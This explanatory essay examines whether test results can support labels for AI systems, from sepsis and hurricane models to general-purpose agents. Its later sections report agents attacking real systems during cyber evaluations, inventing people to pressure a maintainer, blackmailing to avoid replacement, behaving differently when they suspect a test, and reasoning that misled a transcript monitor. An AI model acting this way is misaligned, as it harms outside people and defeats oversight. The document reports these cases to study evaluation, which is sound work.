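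One storm is weak evidence of a forecasting model's accuracy, however many forecasts are made for it, because those forecasts tend to be right or wrong together, like answers to related prompts in a chatbot test. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. Two good seasons are much stronger evidence than one such success.

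A label would also have to name the property being forecast. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that the European Centre's AI weather model was excellent on hurricane tracks in 2025 but a "total flop" on intensity. Its intensity forecasts had basically no skill, meaning no improvement over a simple baseline such as how past storms behaved. "Accurate hurricane forecasts" would be a dangerous label for that model, because people decide whether to evacuate partly based on expected wind strength.

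A fair label for DeepMind's model would give its average error in predicting storm tracks one to five days ahead, next to the official forecast's error for the same storms. It would list these errors separately for each ocean and state which seasons they cover. Intensity would need a separate figure. The label would also state that human forecasters use the model as one source among several and still issue the official forecast.

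### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, so hospitals want early warnings. Epic Systems makes record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

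In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays in the university's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged 183, or 7 per cent, that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

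Epic had not made up its figures. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two differences between the company's test and the hospital's:

- Definition. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities.
- Timing. Epic set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team threw out alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in.

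The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A score that rises when a doctor orders antibiotics appears accurate, but by then the doctor already suspects an infection. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model.

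Later studies mostly supported the Michigan team's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, from March 2026, combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an average AUC of 0.65. But nearly all the variation between results came from differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is not much use to any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June, reported that individual results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

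In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. This time the company's figure, 0.83 to 0.86, proved fairly accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. At each health system, they set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

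| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who got sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many patients it would catch with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's flagged patients had sepsis because it was much rarer there. Wong and colleagues think the model works best on patients who are already developing sepsis when they arrive. Specialist hospitals have more patients who develop it later, after complicated treatment.

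The last column reflects another condition. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The model therefore detected 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis patients.

The result also depends on how researchers count successes. Michigan's AUC of 0.82 was calculated by counting each hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to 0.75. By that measure, staff at the four health systems would have to look into 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis. Measured over a whole hospital stay, they would have to look into four to eight.

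The new study has weaknesses. A computer identified the sepsis cases from records of cultures, antibiotics and organ failure. Doctors who saw an alert may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look better. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Still, a hospital needs this kind of evidence before it relies on a label, and Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own check. The label would also have to give the model's version, because more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, according to Epic.

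### US fact sheets for clinical AI

US regulators have tried to give hospitals this sort of information. In December 2023, the federal office that oversees the certification of health-record software (ASTP/ONC) completed the HTI-1 rule. From 2025, the rule required developers of certified software to give users a fact sheet on each predictive tool they supply. The sheet includes the tool's intended use, training data, measured performance, and any testing on outside data. The rule set no pass mark, so a poor tool could comply as long as its developer described it.

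In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these fact-sheet requirements, as part of a much larger cut to its certification rules. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate access to this information in its contract, which is easier for a big university hospital than for a small rural one.

The sepsis case gives some reason both to keep such fact sheets and to doubt them. Epic's original information sheet contained accuracy figures, but to interpret them a hospital also needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis and the point from which it measured time, and needed staff who understood why those details mattered.

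### Crash tests and the need for a theory

Some researchers think no test result can justify this much trust in modern AI. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) compare AI benchmarks with car crash tests. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash puts less force on the car. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, so regulators don't need to test it at the lower speed. Drug trials also rely on theory. Biologists know that body weight affects how a drug works, so trials can include patients of different weights.

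Stanovsky and colleagues argue that deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, has no such theory, because nobody knows which features of the input a network relies on. They imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In their six-question test, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and the safe ones don't. A toy that refused every request containing "help" would get full marks but would still comply with the request "provide instructions for building a bomb".

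They conclude that a benchmark of any size may fail to predict future behaviour. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices and border control, they want a human to oversee every decision, however well the model scores. For low-risk uses, they suggest warning labels like those on cigarettes.

This is a good argument about the toy, but it is too strong for the medical systems. IDx-DR uses deep learning, and its 87 per cent sensitivity was measured on a sample of real patients. If next year's patients and photographs are like those in the trial, the error rate will be about the same, however the network works internally. A shortcut like the "help" rule would show up as errors on the trial patients, and if it didn't, it would rarely cause errors on similar patients either.

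Stanovsky and colleagues respond that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass a benchmark, so the models end up fitting its quirks. This is a serious problem for benchmarks that developers use repeatedly, but a much less serious one for a trial with new patients and software that the developer can't change.

Stanovsky and colleagues could also reply that IDx-DR has a theory behind it. It contains separate detectors for signs that doctors have long recognised, such as bleeding in the retina, and Abràmoff and colleagues think this makes it more robust. They may well be right, but no one could have predicted from the theory that sensitivity would be 97 per cent in the laboratory and 87 per cent in clinics. Hurricanes are a harder case for Stanovsky and colleagues, because an AI model that learned from past weather now predicts hurricane tracks better than conventional models built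 on the physics of the atmosphere.

A theory is most useful for predicting results in cases that weren't tested. A regulator can use a formula to extend a result from 50 km/h to 30 km/h, but IDx-DR's developer needed a new study to extend its results from one camera to another, and sepsis models need a new check at each hospital. Theories also have gaps. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, and many cars that had done well in older tests did badly.

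Compulsory human oversight would also delay eye screening for people with diabetes. Fewer than half of them have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, and IDx-DR was designed for primary care practices that have no eye specialist. If a specialist had to check every result, many patients would again face the wait that the system was meant to avoid.

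## General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose assistant may draft a letter, explain a contract, fix a program and comfort someone after a divorce. It has no fixed task, so it fails the first of the four conditions. It often fails the second too, because experts can agree on what a photograph of a retina shows but not on what makes a good business plan. If a business that follows the plan loses money two years later, the assistant's testers will probably never find out.

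The remaining condition, that test cases come from the situations the system will meet, fails because nobody can list those situations. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.5 per cent of homework questions and 4 per cent of health questions. In a school where 90 per cent of questions are about homework and the rest are about health, its overall rate is 0.85 per cent, which meets a pass mark of 1 per cent. If 60 per cent are about homework and 40 per cent are about health, the rate is 1.9 per cent. A bigger test would measure the two rates more precisely, but the certifier would still have to guess the mix of questions.

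Users also affect the outcome. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this result. A label based on the models' own answers, though accurate about the models, would have greatly overstated how much they helped people.

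An agent's results also depend on its tools and permissions, which its owner can change after the test. Some models can detect that they are probably being tested, a problem that does not arise with retina scanners.

### What a failed attempt shows

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) admitted that its early tests might have missed some of what models could do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat this as a general limit in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Success at a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but testers can't set an upper bound because they can't try every prompt, tool and further round of training.

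*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model's performance on the institute's simulated networks kept improving as testers let it use more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and was still improving at the limit of 100 million. Testers who had stopped at 10 million would have reported a weaker model. Because performance was still improving, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do to an undefended network. It may be too high for a well-defended one, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

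Testers can guard against underestimating a model's capabilities in a few ways. They can remove obstacles, as UK AISI did in its cyber tests by giving agents internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They can report results at several budgets, so that readers can see whether performance levels off as the budget grows. They can also leave a safety margin. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold, although it had not shown that the model had.

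Failed attempts are much more informative when a model is far below the threshold. If it can't complete the second step of a 30-step attack, even with generous help, a cleverer prompt is unlikely to get it through the rest. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest when a model is close to the threshold, which is also when a certifier most needs an answer. A careful certifier would put the testers' budget, methods and date on the label, and claim only that their attempts failed.

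It is harder still to test what a model will do when nobody is steering it towards harm. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. In an earlier study, UK AISI noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of succeeding. A test would miss such a model unless the test offered a convincing opportunity for sabotage.

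### The incidents of July 2026

Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, is an unusually well-documented case of a test that failed to predict behaviour. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A buyer relying on that evidence would have given the two models about the same grade.

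On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and it later found a fourth incident. Each evaluation was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database.

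UK AISI's own incident came to light in the same week. In this case the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted an exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, and one was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. A human reviewer spotted the code, so it was never accepted, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

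Anthropic first described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet they were using was simulated. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). Anthropic now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It also admitted that it had no warning of such serious misbehaviour from its safety testing before release.

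The immediate reason was that Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such exercises, though it expects that its tests still have other gaps.

In both sets of tests, the testers had switched off the public products' safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so a label on the finished product might have been accurate. But the pre-release tests failed to predict how the model itself would behave, which matters to anyone who uses it with weaker safeguards.

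### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), both analysing the institute's incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes the institute's experiments in full.

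The researchers cut off the record of the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a written summary of their progress, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from there, with another AI model simulating the internet so that nobody could get hurt.

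Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer correctly, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

This gap is a problem for labels based on question-and-answer tests. A safety test that asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have produced a reassuring score, but that score would not have predicted what the model did during a long, frustrating task. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. However, the finding depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models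 showed a clear gap.

To check whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Anthropic had already built a test like this for its September analysis and run it 150 times. The table lists Anthropic's models first, with the three released after Mythos 5 below it.

| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
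|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

In both tests, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.8, the model it had supposedly resembled. Its successors did better in both, but the size of the improvement differed widely. Mythos 5 was 60 times as likely as Opus 5 to misbehave in the institute's test, and less than three times as likely in Anthropic's. A certifier that allowed a misbehaviour rate of up to 5 per cent would pass Opus 5 on the institute's test and fail it on Anthropic's.

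Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's figure includes any severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, while the institute's covers only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic also used an AI "auditor" that tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the company warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. It also doubts the exact ranking. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored 21 and 22 per cent, better than both of the newer models in the table.

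By contrast, the scores of OpenAI's models rose, from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the increase on 28 September, based on tests of that model before its public release. The reasons models gave for stopping help to explain the increase. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles. Both models scored 0 per cent, so a label that gave only the percentage would not show this difference, even though GPT-5.5's score might well rise if an attack were easier.

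### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC (the measure used for the sepsis models) of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

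Models can often recognise a test when asked, but it is harder to tell whether they suspect one when nobody asks. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for such suspicions in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45 per cent of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. But tools that examine a model's internal activity also indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing about it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness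 may be more common than the company believes.

A model's behaviour can differ greatly depending on whether it says it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. This is only a correlation, because the runs may have differed in other ways, but it is what we would expect if models behave better when they think someone is checking.

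A model that suspects its situation is fake can also behave worse than it would in real life. In Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it treated at least part of the situation as fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of those runs, and in the rest it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. A test may therefore make a product look more dangerous than it is if the model thinks it is only playing a game, or safer than it is if the model thinks its character is being tested and behaves better.

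According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found that the newer models misbehaved much less, but they disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while UK AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

Anthropic had several reasons for its view. It built 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning, the habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training lowered its score on this test. The newer models were also less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do something severely harmful even when they reached that conclusion.

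The institute was looking at the other belief. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and in the transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues read, this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Anthropic's evidence doesn't remove this objection, because its scores for biased reasoning also came from simulated scenarios. Alignment training could teach a model both to behave better and to recognise alignment tests, which would make the two explanations very hard to separate.

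Anthropic is probably right that training caused some of the improvement, since it could compare training with and without the extra exercises. But a certifier would do better to adopt the institute's caution. The fall from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent shows that Mythos 5.1 behaves much better in this kind of test. It is still unknown how much of the improvement carries over to real use.

The problem is worse for GPT-6 Astra, whose output correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. Its score of 32 per cent might therefore be higher than it would be in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay experiment for this reason. They still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model has described its situation as a simulation, because some models do the same in real use.

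More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they can be dangerous. UK AISI used to allow internet access, partly for realism, but now restricts it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of worrying properties such as deception and self-preservation, nearly all of them in artificial settings. Three reviewers rated each study on whether its findings would hold in real use, and none got the top rating. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could get that rating for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system will escape human control would have to give it a real chance to escape. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, but newer and more capable models make this problem harder.

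### Predicting success from scales of ability

Other researchers are trying to make test results more predictive. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, first rate tasks instead of models. They wrote 18 scales, most running from 0 to 5, for what a task demands, such as reasoning, attention and subject knowledge. An AI model then used these scales to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

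The next step is to see how a model's success falls as the demand rises. The results on each scale roughly follow an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand of the task, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability, defined as the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If k is 1.5, a model with an ability of 3 on the reasoning scale would succeed on about 82 per cent of tasks at level 2, 18 per cent at level 4 and 5 per cent at level 5.

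A real task makes several demands at once, so Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from all 18 ratings whether a model would succeed. It was right about 88 per cent of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks have misleading names. One benchmark of logical reasoning, based on civil service exams, also demands a good deal of specialist knowledge.

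This could partly solve the problem of the missing population, because a certifier would not have to guess how people will use a model. The certifier could publish the model's abilities on the 18 scales, and a law firm could rate its own tasks and work out where the model is likely to fail.

The 88 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark questions also have known answers, which many real tasks don't. The scales measure what a model can do, so they can't predict whether it will keep to the rules. In one analysis of cyber evaluations, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability.

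### Measuring an agent's reliability

An average success rate also may not show whether an agent fails unpredictably or always on the same tasks. In a test of 100 tasks, for example, agent X might have an 80 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt, while agent Y always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Both average 80 per cent, but if a company runs each task eight times, X can be expected to succeed all eight times on only about 17 per cent of tasks (0.8 to the eighth power), compared with 80 per cent for Y.

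Researchers at Princeton, whose comments on the US testing guidance came up earlier, have tried to turn such differences into measurements. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it cope with reworded instructions and technical faults?
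- Predictability: does it know when it is likely to be wrong?
- Safety: how bad are its failures?

In tests of 14 models, reliability improved only a little as the models became more capable. A label that reports only an average would therefore exaggerate how much safer it has become to leave an agent alone with a task.

These measures would be useful to a buyer, and a certifier can calculate several of them by running an existing test more than once. But they still have the weakness of the underlying test, since an agent that is consistent on a benchmark's airline bookings may be erratic on a customer's invoices. Consistency isn't always good either, since Mythos 5 attacked in every sample of the replay with 16 additions.

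### Evidence from inside the model

If behaviour in a test can mislead, a tester might look at how the model reaches its decisions. The chain of thought is the easiest place to look, but it can mislead too. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, an AI model that reads agents' transcripts for signs of trouble, on the record of Mythos 5's worst incident at Anthropic. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

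Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model directly, and some of their tools translate those numbers into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used such tools on the July incidents, and the results suggested that Mythos 5's written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic called this evidence weak and gave it less weight than the replay experiments.

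Unlike behavioural tests, these methods can change how much a model suspects it is being tested without changing the test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic described experiments that suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. In some of them, the model then misbehaved more often. This is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a correlation would be. The same experiment on Mythos 5.1 could help to settle the disagreement over why it attacked so rarely, though not completely, because suppressing one signal may disturb others and researchers can't be sure they have found every form of suspicion.

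Certifiers can't rely heavily on such tools yet. In the July incidents, the tools gave Anthropic only weak evidence, even though it was examining its own models and already knew what they had done. Finding an unknown fault in someone else's model would be harder. If the developer gave it access to the model's internals, a certifier could reasonably refuse a label because of an alarming result, but finding nothing would not yet be enough reason to grant one.

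## Systems that change after testing

Even with a perfect test, a certifier would learn only about the system it tested. The behaviour of an AI product depends on several parts, and its owner can change any of them:

- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation
- the filters that block dangerous requests or answers
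- the tools, such as a search engine or a mail program
- the permissions, which determine what an agent may do without asking
- the connected data, such as a mailbox or a company's files

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, add less visible parts, including the logic that decides which model receives a request. They point out that current rules focus mainly on the weights, although many changes happen elsewhere.

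An owner can make an AI product riskier by changing a single permission, even if the model stays the same. In a hypothetical example, two email assistants use the same model, but one only writes drafts for the user to check, while the other also has permission to send them. Attackers send each assistant's users 10,000 emails containing hidden instructions to forward confidential invoices, and the model obeys 50 of them. If users spot nine out of ten suspicious drafts, the drafting assistant leaks invoices five times and the sending assistant 50 times. The model would get the same score for resisting hidden instructions in both products, so buyers could not use a label on the model to tell which assistant is safer.

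Some evidence suggests that the task and tools can matter more than the model. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), agents built on Claude Sonnet committed safety violations in 2 per cent of system-administration runs and in every run that involved communicating research. Agents built on the smaller Claude Haiku showed almost the same pattern. However, there were only 19 Haiku runs, and both models come from one company.

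### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran the best-known early study of changing models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. By June, a label based on the March results would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

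GPT-4 had not necessarily become worse at arithmetic. The researchers had told it to reason step by step, but its answers fell from an average of 638 characters in March to four in June because it skipped the reasoning and nearly always answered that the number was not prime. Half the numbers were prime, so giving that answer every time would score 50 per cent.

Those versions are old now, but models still change under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. Two of the providers that the researchers contacted declined to give details,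 and one of the two said it makes changes regularly.

This monitoring would cost a certifier about 14 cents a year per service. But it works only if the service reveals the probabilities of the words it generates, and some services don't. It also can't show whether a change it detects matters.

Abraham and Bucknall also checked whether outsiders could connect published safety results to the product on sale. Seven of nine model developers published safety figures. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and not for every figure. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering them was the one in the safety report. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence.

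### Further training

Companies often train a general model further on their own material, such as old customer-service chats. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues warned in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that this can weaken a model's safeguards even if the new material is harmless.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained four small models on harmless material such as maths problems, computer code and legal texts, producing 16 new versions. Fifteen of these refused harmful requests less often than the originals. Training on code reduced one model's refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points and another's by 64.5, so the subject of the training material does not reliably predict its effect. Seth and colleagues advise measuring each version that a company deploys.

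Other studies also found that further training has mixed effects on safety. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical models was safer than the general models it came from, but three other families were less safe than theirs. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the effect also depends on the language of the training material.

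Retesting a retrained model reliably is hard. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that even trivial changes to the training set-up could shift the safety results. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the conclusion can also depend on the choice of benchmark and judge. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 80 per cent of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22 per cent on another.

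A standard safety test may also miss the damage. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote two sets of 3,000 replies for an office assistant. In one set, the assistant asked before looking in emails or files, while in the other it decided for itself what to use. The researchers trained copies of several models on each set and tested them on unrelated situations involving private information. Models trained to ask first were almost unaffected, but those trained to decide for themselves made the right choice 70 per cent less often on average.

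Goel and colleagues also trained two models on real customer-service conversations. The models' privacy scores fell by 17 and 19 per cent, but their scores on the agent-safety benchmark AgentHarm changed by at most 2 per cent, so a certifier that repeated only AgentHarm would have renewed the label.

Seth and colleagues describe a similar case at a smaller scale. They trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by only four percentage points. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that relied on traits such as sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 per cent. Every percentage in that test corresponds to a whole number of twenty-fourths, which suggests the test may have had as few as 24 prompts. The original model also did badly on it, so a lender should not have used either version.

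### Whether a service runs the model it advertises

Many companies sell access to models that others developed. They can save money by compressing the model or by sending some requests to a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services with Meta's original Llama models and found that 11 produced a different pattern of answers. This does not prove cheating, because a provider may have compressed a model or added features for legitimate reasons.

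Unofficial resellers are a bigger concern. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 model services from three resellers and found that 11 failed an identity check based on each model's characteristic answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent on a medical test through the official service and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks are probabilistic and cannot establish what a seller intended.

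A dishonest provider can also prepare for an audit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe one that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. They also trained programs to tell compressed models' answers from those of the originals, but the programs did no better than chance.

Newer audits are better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sends a service 200 requests, scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, and counts the answers that remain very surprising after allowing for the provider's settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents. When a substitute model answered a tenth of the requests, the audit caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, and it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7 per cent of the time.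 In one experiment, it never detected the substitute, which was an older release of the same model. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't audit closed models such as Claude or GPT this way.

### Exact versions, expiry dates and triggers

The most direct remedy is for the certifier to identify the exact configuration on the label using hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. It can identify a secret system prompt without revealing it. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate already gives every version a hash and keeps old versions available. However, even the smallest correction to a system prompt produces a new hash and so invalidates the label. A fixed hash also can't cover a mailbox that receives new emails every hour.

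Expiry dates take less work, but they don't depend on what has changed in the system. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III. At deepseek-chat's pace, a system would go through about 25 releases in that time.

The Act therefore also requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For most high-risk systems, the provider itself judges whether a change affects compliance.

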